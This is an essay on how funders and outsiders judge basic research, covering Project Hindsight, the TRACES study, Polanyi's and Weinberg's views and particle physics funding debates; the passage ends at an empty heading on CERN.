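# How basic research is judged when outsiders cannot read its results

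## What makes basic research hard for outsiders to judge

Basic research is done to gain knowledge, with no particular application as its immediate goal. Funders usually have to decide whether to support it before it has any use, and often without being able to follow it. Suppose a foundation has two million dollars left and two groups have each applied for all of it. The mathematicians want to classify the symmetries of certain high-dimensional spaces, and the biologists want to know how a microbe from hot springs repairs its DNA. Nobody at the foundation can understand either proposal past the first page. Neither group expects its work to have a use within ten years, and both have letters from eminent colleagues who call the work important.

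The foundation is an outsider, meaning that it must judge research without the knowledge needed to check it. Officials and voters are outsiders to nearly all research, and so are most scientists. A number theorist on the foundation's board could judge the research on the microbe little better than a banker could.

### Basic, applied and use-inspired research

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for measuring research spending, distinguishes basic from applied research by the researcher's aim. Researchers do basic research to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view, and applied research to gain new knowledge for a specific practical aim. The manual divides basic research into "pure" research, done only to advance knowledge, and "oriented" research, done in the expectation that it will help with some broad class of problems, such as saving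 energy.

Mission-oriented research cuts across this division. A sponsor sets a problem, and whatever helps to solve it counts, basic or applied. A navy that pays for fluid dynamics because it wants quieter submarines is running mission-oriented research, even if the mathematicians on its payroll never think about submarines. (AI safety research, which people often compare with basic science, also starts from a problem that somebody wants solved.)

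Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, objected to placing "basic" and "applied" research at opposite ends of one line. He drew two axes instead, one for the wish to understand and one for the wish to be useful. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the three kinds of research that result. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the structure of the atom, Thomas Edison wanted products, and Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and practical use. Stokes called work like Pasteur's use-inspired basic research. He also attacked the belief that knowledge flows only from basic research to applied. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that he nevertheless did not want governments to favour Pasteur's kind of work over the others.

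The economist Richard Nelson came to a similar view after studying the invention of the transistor. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he admitted that in the 1950s he had half believed that basic researchers work with little awareness of applications. But at Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted. Shockley inferred that the accepted theory of semiconductors was wrong or incomplete, and the theoretical work that followed led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson now places by far the largest part of modern research in fields that exist to solve practical problems, such as oncology, materials science and computer science.

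If the biologists add a paragraph about cancer, the foundation will find their proposal easier to like, but it will be no better able to tell whether the experiments can work or whether findings about a microbe would apply to tumours.

### Legibility

The foundation lacks what the political scientist James Scott called "legibility." In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described a society as legible when officials can read it from a distance. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers let a tax collector work out what a village owed without visiting it. Scott also described how making something legible can damage it. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and at first very profitable. The second planting did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil alive.

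Research is illegible when only people with specialised knowledge, and sometimes only its authors, can judge whether it is correct or important. Legibility is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A paper in algebra may be perfectly legible to two hundred algebraists and closed to everyone else. Illegible research can be good or bad, and outsiders have difficulty judging it because both kinds can look the same to them.

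### Correct, important, useful

Outsiders tend to ask whether research is "any good", which combines three questions: whether the result is correct, whether it matters to other researchers, and whether it will be useful to anyone else.

A theory can be well established in its field before even knowledgeable people can name a technical use for it. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) recalled sitting with Bertrand Russell on a BBC radio panel in January 1945, when someone asked about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, although the theory was forty years old, physicists accepted it, and much of their subject rested on it. Within months the atomic bomb exploded, and its energy came from a loss of mass in accordance with Einstein's equation. This example may give relativity too much credit, since the equation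 accounts for the energy but not for how to release it, and Polanyi estimated that a dozen or more further major discoveries had to come before the bomb.

An outsider who hears that experts have confirmed a result learns something about its correctness but very little about its importance or usefulness, because these qualities do not always occur together. Polanyi considered the discovery of Neptune a feat of the highest daring that had no great importance for the system of science. Nelson notes that some drugs work although medical scientists cannot explain how, so a discovery can be useful before anyone has a correct theory of it.

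### Why someone has to choose

Nelson argued in 1959 that markets do not pay for basic research in the right amount. If they did, no foundation or ministry would need to judge it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the argument its general form, and Trajtenberg (2012), in *Can the Nelson-Arrow Paradigm Still Be the Beacon of Innovation Policy?*, named it after both economists.

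Kenneth Arrow observed that research produces information, which is expensive to make and very cheap to copy. Society gains most when everyone can use it free of charge, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagined a firm that finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. For the firm to be fully rewarded, it would have to be paid by everyone who uses the metal for that property, by any rival that is prompted to test related metals, and by everyone who benefits from the rival's discovery. No workable patent law could secure all these payments. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used in other research, where their value is most uncertain and payment is hardest to collect. *Promoting Research and Development*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of James Watson and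 Francis Crick, who received a tiny fraction of the economic benefits of discovering DNA's structure.

Risk adds to the problem because nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Large firms can spread the risk over many projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect remedy. He concluded that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research, especially in more basic research. Governments and nonprofit organizations have to make up the difference.

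Terence Kealey, a biomedical researcher, has attacked the case for government science funding. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, replies with an example from his own field, where private firms pay for virtually all modern drug development but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) grants that the theoretical objections to public support are serious, but finds that the evidence still favours the presumption that markets underfund research. Nelson later complained that "market failure" is a thin explanation of why universities do research, because it describes only what markets do badly, but he did not withdraw his conclusion that markets underfund basic research.

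The argument does not settle which research to buy. Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. The buyer therefore relies on something else, such as the average value of similar information in the past. The foundation with its two proposals is in this position, and the average value of past work in algebra is a poor guide to the value of one project in algebra.

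### Why the choice is hard

Delay is the most obvious obstacle. Forty years passed between relativity and the atomic bomb. Even physicists can be slow to accept a new theory. Polanyi estimated that they took eleven years to accept Max Planck's quantum theory. A programme officer who backs the right project may well retire before anyone can tell, and so learns little from experience.

The returns are also very uneven. Suppose the foundation makes a hundred grants of $2 million each, and one leads to something worth $400 million while the rest lead to nothing. The programme has doubled its money, but a critic who examines twenty grants at random has an 80% chance of finding only failures, while an admirer who starts with the famous success finds a two-hundredfold return. The admirer's error is survivorship bias, which means judging by known successes without counting similar failures, and it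 is easy to make. When Arrow suggested that governments might set research budgets by past rates of return, the encouraging study he cited was about hybrid corn, which was already a known success.

Even this calculation assumes that funders know the odds, and often they don't. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had both relied too readily on probabilities. In many real cases, he wrote, the people involved had not even imagined the course that events took, so they could hardly have estimated its probability. Arrow's practical advice still holds up fairly well. At the start of an inquiry the evidence barely favours one line of work over another, and each study makes the choice clearer, so a funder should begin with a wide variety of projects and drop the less promising ones as results arrive. This advice helps a government that can give a thousand grants but is of little use to a foundation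 that can give only one.

Outsiders can ask experts to judge basic research, but those experts often have a stake in the answer. Müller (2026), in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, draws on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and evaluator in research funding. He observes that in specialised fields, many of the best-qualified reviewers have worked with the likely applicants. Strict conflict-of-interest rules then push panels towards reviewers further from the field, who rely on formal quality and prestige because they cannot assess the substance. The essay offers one insider's observations and no data on how often this happens, but the dilemma is hard to deny.

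### Polanyi's case for leaving it to scientists

Polanyi thought that outsiders should mostly stop trying to judge basic research. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. They would fit almost nothing together if each took a share of the pieces into a separate room, so they need to work in sight of one another, where each can see what the last move has made possible and act on it. A director who assigned every move would reduce the group to the powers of one mind. Scientists coordinate as the helpers do, by responding to each newly published result.

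Specialists need some way to value one another's work, since no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science. Polanyi argued that they can do this because their fields overlap. A scientist can judge the fields next to his own, scientists in those fields can judge the fields next to theirs, and this chain of overlapping fields carries common standards from astronomy to medicine. He opposed attempts to direct research towards social ends, writing, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He thought money should follow scientists' shared opinion towards growing fields and away from exhausted ones, and that it made no difference who supplied it.

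One of Polanyi's two main pieces of evidence was the radio panel, which he took to show that practical benefits are unpredictable. It shows less than he claimed, because by January 1945 the United States had been secretly building the bomb for years, and physicists had recognised the possibility in 1939. Polanyi and Russell lacked access to this work more than they lacked foresight. His claim holds much better for 1905, when Einstein could not have had any such use in mind.

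The other was an episode in Britain in 1945, when the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had signed the request, called the reports "rather disappointing", and their effect on the universities seems to have been negligible. Polanyi read this as proof that no central authority can improve on science's spontaneous growth. One episode, told by a man who had opposed the plan from the start, is not enough to support that conclusion. The committees also consisted of distinguished scientists, so their failure is at least as much evidence against having experts rank whole fields as it is against lay interference.

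The deeper problem is that a field can go on approving its own work indefinitely. Its members referee one another's papers, fill its posts and train its recruits, and nothing in this process requires them to produce anything that outsiders would miss. Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion sometimes errs and suppresses original work, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. His example was Lord Rayleigh, who in 1947 published experiments with astonishing implications for atomic physics. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but disbelieved them anyway, and appear to have missed nothing. This example concerns the rejection of a wrong result, so it doesn't show that a community would stop accepting empty ones.

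Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods provide a partial check, because a field also needs the respect of neighbouring fields. This check depends on scientists in those fields being able to read the work, so it weakens as a field grows more specialised. The physicist Alvin Weinberg soon tried to make the neighbours' view an explicit criterion for funding. Polanyi's system also has a political drawback. On Márta Fehér's reading, it requires a state that expects no return on its money and surrenders to the authority of science, much as a king who appoints and pays the judges remains under the law. But Polanyi's scientists also write the standards they apply, whereas judges apply laws that others have made.

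### What outsiders use instead

Funders who decline to surrender the choice need proxies, things that an outsider can observe and use in place of the value of the research. Six recur:

- Expert opinion: researchers in the same or a nearby field score a proposal or vouch for a result, which is what peer review means.
- Track record: the funder backs people whose earlier work turned out well, as Polanyi wanted universities to do when they filled a chair.
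- Citations: the funder counts how often other papers refer to the work, and so measures the attention of researchers.
- Retrospective tracing: analysts start from a finished technology and work back to the research it drew on.
- Performance on a practical task: researchers use their method to do something whose success a non-specialist can see.
- Formal checking: a program verifies every logical step of a proof, which can settle whether the theorem follows and leaves its importance untouched.

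Each proxy helps answer some of the three questions but not others, so a funder can go wrong by mistaking a good answer to one question for an answer to another. Proxies also change the behaviour of the people they measure. Müller applies Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Applicants make their proposals easier to assess, much as the foresters Scott describes planted trees in rows. They learn to promise definite outcomes and to present preliminary results, and they lose points for honestly writing "it is not yet known".

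Asking the same questions about each judgement makes it possible to compare cases as different as an audit of weapons research and the verdict on a proof. The questions are who judged, what they could see, which proxy they used, what they decided, what followed, and whether the decision was reasonable given what was known at the time. The outcome does not settle the last question. A funder that turned down the one success among the hundred grants may have had no way to tell it from the other ninety-nine, and a funder that backed it may have been lucky.

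## Project Hindsight and TRACES, two attempts to trace technology back to research

Tracing a finished technology back to the research behind it seems the most direct way to find out what research is worth. Two US government agencies tried this on a large scale in the 1960s. The Department of Defense found that recent curiosity-driven research had contributed almost nothing directly to its new weapons. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, found that every innovation it examined had origins in curiosity-driven research. These findings can both be true because the agencies traced the history back to different dates and counted different things.

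### Why the Defense Department looked back

US military spending on research in science and technology rose from about $115 million in 1945 to $1.5 billion in 1963, and critics wanted to know what the money had bought. Raymond Isenson, an army colonel, directed a study that he hoped would test their complaints, which he set out in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Some thought NASA and the NSF could supply most of the science the military needed. Others said that researchers were producing results faster than anyone could use them, that further spending would buy little, or that military grants kept the best professors away from their students.

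Harold Brown, the department's director of research and engineering, ordered the full study in July 1965 after some smaller trials. He wanted to know which ways of managing research led to results that people used, and how much of the improvement in new weapons was due to the department's spending on research. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006), a later study on the same model, attributes the project partly to questions in Congress about the benefits of defence research.

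Scientists and engineers, mostly from the military's own laboratories, did the tracing. They could follow much of the work they examined, so they were only partly outsiders. Most members of Congress could not follow it and had to rely on counts and percentages.

### How the teams traced a weapon

Isenson's teams studied 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, two sea mines, a howitzer, a radar, a night-vision scope, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Wherever possible, they compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and looked only for knowledge that the older system had not used.

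A team had about three months for each system. It read the technical documents, met the engineers who had designed the main components, and asked them where they had used new science or technology. Each engineer named a document or a person as the source. The team then traced the idea back from that source to earlier ones until it reached whoever had it first.

Project Hindsight counted "research or exploratory development events". An event begins when somebody has a new idea and ends when the first tests show that it can work. It is brief enough for an investigator to identify who did the work and who paid for it. A long line of development becomes a chain of several events. The new howitzer, for example, was light enough for a helicopter to carry and had about 40% more range than the old one. Isenson attributed these improvements to between five and seven events, including the production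 of a better steel. The step from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about fifty events.

The teams documented 710 events in all. Isenson estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two or three times as many. Coverage ranged from about 20% of the likely events for the transport aircraft to over 95% for the mines. The trial studies had shown that results depended heavily on the investigator's experience, because he had to recognise what was new in a design before he could ask where it came from.

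### What Hindsight found

The teams classed 91% of the events as research in technology and 9% as research in science, which they divided by motive. Directed research began with a stated problem, and the researchers reported to the people who had it. Undirected research began with a phenomenon that interested a scientist, who reported to other scientists. Nearly all the science was directed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering said that less than 0.5% of all events came mainly from a wish to extend knowledge. Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, who had championed the project inside the department, gave the figure as 0.3%, or two events out of 710, in a 1967 summary in *Science*.

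Directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon. Some of the undirected research took 20 years or more.

Daniel Greenberg, a journalist at *Science*, reported in 1966 that the NSF and the White House's Office of Science and Technology, which defended undirected research, had expressed concern about a draft of the first report. The draft called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The published version said that the contributions of recent science "were greatest when the effort was oriented". The new wording showed that directed research had contributed more but left out how little undirected research had contributed. The change was one of emphasis, though, and the small percentage appeared in print the following year.

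By 1969 the Defense Department was distancing itself from the conclusion that basic research had contributed little to its weapons. In the preface to the final report it wrote that the study "did not examine the role of basic science" and that the department's commitment to such research had not changed. This may have been diplomacy, but it was also accurate, because Isenson had asked which recent ideas distinguished a new weapon from an old one, and very little undirected research could have shown up in the answer.

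### The National Science Foundation's answer

The National Science Foundation (NSF) commissioned its own tracing study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials for electronics) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them).

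The researchers drew historical charts for each innovation, going back as far as the 1850s. They sorted the key events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. Non-mission research, which is close to what Isenson called undirected research, made up about 70% of the events and was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. The National Science Foundation concluded that non-mission research had provided the starting point for the rest of the work in all five cases.

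The NSF had as much at stake in this result as the Defense Department had in its own. Two of the five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for doing science, so scientists would naturally appear in their histories. The charts may still be accurate, but with only five cases, a different list could have produced a quite different percentage.

### How one history can give both answers

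Suppose the history of a new radar has 100 steps, all equally easy to find. (The numbers are invented.) Fifty steps came before 1935, and 45 of those were undirected research. The other 50 came later, when engineers and mission-oriented researchers did most of the work, and only five of those steps were undirected. The older radar that the new one replaces already used four of those five, along with 15 of the other 45 later steps.

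| What the analyst counts | Undirected steps | Other steps | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, with the 45 later steps by engineers and mission-oriented researchers grouped into 15 milestones | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| The whole history, step by step | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Only the steps since 1935 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Only the steps since 1935 that the older radar lacked | 1 | 30 | 3% |
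| The same, with each of the 30 other steps split in two | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |

Every row describes the same radar. Without making a factual error, an analyst could use the first rule to claim that undirected research is the main source of technology, or the last rule to claim that it hardly matters.

The start date makes the most difference in this example, and it probably did in Hindsight too. Isenson's teams generally traced technology back no further than 1945 and science no further than 1935. He reported that fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from empirical research, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. He also remarked that the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far outnumber the recent events. Counting those uses would give a result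 much more like that of TRACES.

Project Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier generation, which left out more of the science, because engineers who improve a missile mostly keep the physics and change the parts. The NSF's researchers asked instead how an innovation had become possible, which brings in the knowledge that earlier and later versions share.

Lyons and colleagues describe how both choices affected their own study. They traced 134 critical events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, again by comparison with older systems, and most of the events fell late in development. They warn against concluding from this that basic research is unimportant. They write that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back through solid-state physics to early twentieth-century quantum theory and found critical events all along the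 way. They left these out because the army would have learned little from the origins of quantum theory about how it had improved on its older tank. They also disagree with Isenson's view that science had mostly served to explain what engineers were already using, and hold that basic research supplies the foundations directly. Neither their count nor his can settle this disagreement, because both studies excluded most of the foundations.

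The results also depend on what counts as an event. Lyons and colleagues included management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine for the tank, which Isenson's definition would have excluded. Neither definition includes education. Isenson thought that training was a major benefit of undirected research, and he had some evidence. About 10.5% of the contributors in his sample held a doctorate, compared with 1.2% in a survey of the defence and aerospace workforce. The 23 universities with the most military research money had awarded about a quarter of the country's doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering, but about half of those held by the contributors. Isenson acknowledged that better students may simply have chosen those universities. But if the research did help to train the contributors, its effect is spread across hundreds of events, nearly all of which are counted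 as technology.

### The transistor as one event in 710

Equal weighting is the hardest of these choices to defend. If every event counts the same, the invention of the transistor and an improved way of welding aluminium each make up one part in 710 of the total, or 0.14%.

Isenson thought it reasonable to give equal weight to the contributions within a single weapon. He argued that even the transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries, because the computer needs all its parts.

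Parts that need one another can still differ in value. A cake needs both flour and an oven, but the flour is much easier to replace. Isenson's own account of the capacitors also weakens his case. Engineers developed small tantalum capacitors because they saw that bulky components would waste the transistor's small size. The transistor was therefore a reason for the capacitor work as well as an event itself, but it gets no credit for this when all events count equally.

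He conceded later in the report that equal weights make sense only within one system, and that an event must be worth more if many systems use its results. The transistor is the obvious example. In all 20 systems he found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something: the transistor, with its solid-state relatives, and the thermal battery. An analyst who weighted events by how much change they caused would have to put the transistor near the top.

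The other choices also affect how the transistor is counted. Physicists worked out much of the theory of electrons in crystals in the late 1920s and early 1930s, before the study's window opens in 1935. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering nevertheless grants that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the device. The invention itself falls inside the window, in 1947, but Bell Laboratories wanted a better amplifier, so the research looks directed by Isenson's definitions. And the transistor should not appear in a comparison between the two Minuteman missiles, because the first Minuteman already had a transistorised computer. The method can therefore credit the transistor to directed research or leave it out, even though the invention depended on years of undirected physics.

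### How long research takes to become useful

The delays reported in the two studies depend partly on how far back each study looked. Development of the Hound Dog missile began in 1956. If an investigator traces its science back no further than 1935, the longest delay he can find is 21 years, and any average he calculates will leave out the slowest cases. Hindsight's "20 or more years" for undirected research is therefore close to the longest delay the method could detect for some of the systems, and the true delays may have been much longer.

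TRACES has a different weakness. It measures the time between a research event and a later innovation, which can be longer than the time the finding went unused. Suppose a discovery about magnetism in 1926 improved telephones in 1931 and contributed to a videotape recorder in 1956. The delay between the discovery and the recorder is 30 years, although engineers first benefited from the discovery after five.

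The broad pattern is still believable. Research on a known problem tends to reach use sooner than research done out of curiosity, if only because somebody is already waiting for the result. That makes Hindsight a reasonable guide to a narrow question. A general who wants a better torpedo within ten years should pay people to work on torpedoes. (Long delays are a more serious difficulty for a field that may have a deadline, as many AI safety researchers believe theirs does.)

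### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, published a larger tracing study in *Science* in 1976. They wanted something more systematic than the anecdotes both sides told about research funding. They asked physicians and specialists to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous thirty years. The list included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Then, with the help of consultants, they worked out what knowledge each advance had required, went through about 4,000 scientific articles, and identified 529 as key.

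In 41% of the key articles, the authors had no clinical goal. Comroe and Dripps classed a larger share, about 62%, as basic research because they counted any work that sought the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason for seeking it. By this test, a doctor who investigated why her patients' blood pressure rose was doing basic research, even though she had a practical use in mind. Stokes later grouped such work with Pasteur's. Readers who take "basic" to mean "done without a use in mind" will therefore overestimate how much of the research came from curiosity alone.

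Letting clinicians choose the advances improved on TRACES. The choice of key articles was much less sound, because it rested on the judgement of two men and their consultants, who knew what question the study was meant to settle. Jonathan Grant and colleagues reported in 2003 that they had tried and failed to replicate the study. They judged that its method was not repeatable, reliable or valid, and thought it too weak to justify spending more on basic medical research.

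Grant's team then tried another method on a different field, the intensive care of newborn babies. Specialists again chose the leading advances, but this time the team followed citations back through several generations of papers. The team classed between 2% and 21% of the research as basic, far below 62%.

The low figure doesn't refute the high one, since the field, the definition and the method had all changed. Citations also leave out much of the older research that a paper depends on. A paper on how to ventilate premature babies will cite other ventilator trials but not the chemists who discovered oxygen. But other researchers could not reproduce Comroe and Dripps's procedure, so the 62% should not be quoted as a measurement. Later analysts have used large databases to trace drugs back to government grants. Their procedure is easier to repeat, but they still have to decide how far back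 to go and what to count.

### Counterfactuals, failures and the next grant

Even a complete and perfectly weighted history would leave out the counterfactual value of the research, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A trace of the transistor ends at Bell Laboratories. But in 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, independently built a very similar device. If Bell's team had failed, the world might have waited a year or so for the transistor, and the difference Bell made would be the value of having it that much sooner.

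Isenson tried to estimate the return on research by asking what it would cost to do the same job with older equipment. He calculated that the navy would need at least 40 old radars to match one of its new ones, and would have to put 39 of them on additional ships. No navy would have bought those ships, because it would have accepted poorer radar or found another way to improve it.

The same gap affects his finding about who paid. Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally likely to produce something useful for weapons, about 40% of the events would have come from outside funding, but only about 5% did. Isenson inferred that the department could not rely on others to produce the knowledge it needed. He may have been right, but the count doesn't establish it,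 because others had little reason to pay for missile research while the department was already doing so.

Failed research is missing too, except for failures that contributed to a later success. The air force's Navaho missile never entered service, but Isenson's teams repeatedly traced the guidance systems and engines of later missiles back to it. This method could not lead them to a project that had contributed nothing to a later system. Isenson roughly estimated that the events behind the 20 systems had cost about $600 million, or 6% of the department's research spending over the period. The other 94% went to research for other equipment, research that had not yet been used, and failures, in proportions that nobody had measured.

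Isenson acknowledged that he had studied only successes, but he then argued that other ways of managing research must have worked less well because they had not shown such a high rate of use. This argument suffers from survivorship bias. If two kinds of laboratory each produced ten useful events, they would look equally good in a study of successes, even if one had run fifty projects and the other a thousand.

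For a funder, the worst limitation of a trace is that it describes past research and gives little guidance on the next grant. Isenson used the share of scientific events and their cost to suggest that, if new weapons were the only aim, the budget for mathematics and physical science might be about a tenth the size of the budget for weapons technology. But the share of events partly reflects how much the department had already chosen to spend on science. The average value of past spending is also a poor guide to what one more grant would add, since the best projects may already have their money. Even a funder in 1930 who knew that undirected physics would lead to the transistor would have had to decide which physicists to fund.

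## Particle physics and the criteria for choosing what to fund

That decision was especially awkward in particle physics. The field, also called high-energy physics, studies the smallest constituents of matter, mostly by smashing particles together at high energy. Its machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars and later billions, its researchers promise no practical use, and few outsiders can follow the results. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann once tried to explain the origin of the word "quark" to the congressional committee that oversaw accelerators. John Anderson, who heard the explanation as a congressman, admitted in *Remarks by John B. Anderson* that it "went over my head."

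### Weinberg's criteria

In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), Alvin Weinberg argued that governments should compare whole fields of science openly. As director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, he had watched US government spending on research and development rise from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Officials rarely had to refuse anyone while budgets grew that fast, but Weinberg expected the growth to end. He warned that if scientists would not choose between oceanography and particle physics, congressional committees and budget officials would do it for them.

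The government already took advice from panels of specialists, but Weinberg complained that on these panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." A particle physicist can say whether a colleague will do an experiment well. He is badly placed to say whether anyone should do it, because hardly anything seems as important to him as particle physics. Weinberg therefore separated two internal criteria, which specialists can apply, from three external ones, which he thought mattered more. The internal criteria are:

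- Ripeness: whether researchers can see how to make progress on the field's main problems.
- Competence: whether the people in the field are any good.

The external criteria are:

- Technological merit: whether the research serves a technological aim that is itself worthwhile.
- Scientific merit: how much the research contributes to neighbouring sciences.
- Social merit: whether it serves human welfare and values, such as health, defence, national prestige or cooperation between countries.

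Weinberg judged a field's scientific merit, unusually, by how much it helped neighbouring fields. Specialists share assumptions that they never state, so referees check whether a paper follows the field's rules but seldom question whether the rules make sense. Weinberg quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who feared that a branch of mathematics too far from its empirical origins would turn "baroque". Weinberg thought the same could happen to any science. He also saw science as one structure, in which a field that supports its neighbours deserves more money than an isolated one. X-rays, for example, mattered mostly because they let researchers in other fields see things they never could before.

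Polanyi had trusted overlapping fields to keep standards even across science. Weinberg wanted each field's review panel to include people from neighbouring fields, for example low-energy physicists on a high-energy physics panel and people from nuclear energy on a low-energy physics panel. He compared these members to an engineer who has to finish a reactor on time and whose opinion of the research done for it is usually useful but sometimes wrong. He even sympathised with Mortimer Taube, who had called research on non-numerical uses of computers fraudulent, although he thought Taube had failed to make the case against machine translation.

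### High-energy physics against molecular biology

Weinberg applied his criteria to five fields and rated molecular biology highest. Biologists had just begun to crack the genetic code, their work mattered to genetics and microbiology, and it seemed likely to help with cancer and viral disease. He gave the field an A+ for scientific merit. Since it already had enough money, he wanted the government to pay for many more students.

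Alvin Weinberg gave high-energy physics top marks on the internal criteria because its researchers were "the best" and had plenty to do and knew how to do it. On the external criteria, he wrote, it "rates poorly". He judged that few of its discoveries had affected the rest of science and that it had almost no direct bearing on technology or human welfare. He would have accepted this in a field that needed few resources, but particle physics required a lot of money and, above all, brilliant people who could have done more for science and humanity elsewhere. He said he would rate its social value higher if East and West built the next giant accelerator together.

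An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee which discoveries will help other fields. Weinberg conceded that when physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. He responded by exempting small projects. Society supports artists and musicians on a small scale without asking what they are for, and he thought it should support cheap science on the internal criteria alone. Scientists would have to justify only expensive work to outsiders. This seems to me the most useful part of his scheme, because it demands the most justification where a mistake would waste the most money.

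Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, replied the following year in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*, published in *Physics Today*. He accepted all three external criteria but rejected the grade given to particle physics. Protons and neutrons make up the nuclei of all atoms, so he could not see how their inner structure could be remote from the rest of science. He argued that most scientists had no use for relativity either, but it had changed everyone's understanding of space and time. He added that astronomers had recently found violent events at the centres of galaxies that released so much energy that subnuclear particles probably played a part.

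Weisskopf took illuminating another field to mean changing how scientists picture nature, while Weinberg took it to mean helping scientists in neighbouring fields do their own work. Weinberg could find few who were "waiting breathlessly" for news from particle physics, except possibly cosmologists. He contrasted this with quantum mechanics. In 1926, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, and the new theory let chemists and others make progress at once. He added that relativity had been cheap.

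Weinberg's grades have held up fairly well. Molecular biology deserved its A+. Weisskopf's example of the violent galaxies did not work out as he hoped, because astronomers now explain them by matter falling into giant black holes. Particle physics has, however, become important to cosmology, the exception Weinberg had allowed. Weinberg did worst on nuclear energy, his own field. He admitted his bias, gave the field high marks, and predicted that within ten or fifteen years a modest effort could produce reactors able to draw on millions of years' worth of fuel. Such breeder reactors are still rare, which lends some support to his warning about letting enthusiasts grade their own fields.

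Scientists can also misjudge neighbouring fields. Writing in Physics Today in 1970, Freeman Dyson recalled the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge after the war, when Lawrence Bragg was moving it out of nuclear physics. Francis Crick was there, a physicist who seemed to have lost interest in physics. Dyson and most of his fellow theorists decided that they had nothing to learn from "this bunch of clowns", and he left for America to find real physics. A panel of these clever young theorists would have voted against radio astronomy and molecular biology, the two fields Bragg had fostered, which Dyson by 1970 thought were probably at least as important as high-energy physics.

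The criteria nevertheless lasted. Gibbons (1970) used them in *The CERN 300 GeV accelerator*, a case study of CERN's next big machine. Bromley (2003), who had been science adviser to the first President Bush for four years, returned to them in *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*.

### Robert Wilson's answer to Congress

In April 1969 the physicist Robert Wilson testified before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the accelerator he was building at Batavia, Illinois. The American Physical Society recounts that some members of Congress doubted whether such an expensive machine served the national interest. Senator John Pastore asked whether it had anything to do with the country's security, and Wilson said it did not. Pastore then asked whether it would help the United States compete with the Russians.

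According to the transcript in Fermilab's *Some Words of Wilson*, Wilson granted only that the technology might matter to defence in the long run, though he could have talked about radar or the bomb. He grouped the accelerator with good painting, sculpture and poetry, as things that people honour in their country, and said the new knowledge had "nothing to do directly with defending our country, except to make it worth defending."

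In Weinberg's terms, Wilson did not claim technological merit and argued from social merit instead. That was honest, and the committee's members could judge social merit as well as any physicist. But the same argument could be made for a telescope, an opera house, or an accelerator at half the price, so it could not help them decide how much to spend. Weinberg had already asked whether putting a man on the moon brought a country more prestige than, say, fixing the waterlogged farmland of the Indus valley, and he had no way to measure the prestige from either.

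The speech can't have won the machine alone, though people sometimes tell the story that way, because the government had already chosen the site in 1966 and builders had broken ground in December 1968. Local interest also played a part. In *Remarks by Representative Craig Hosmer*, he told accelerator specialists that Congress "enjoys no public reputation for pristine objectivity" about geography.

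### Comparing CERN with its rivals

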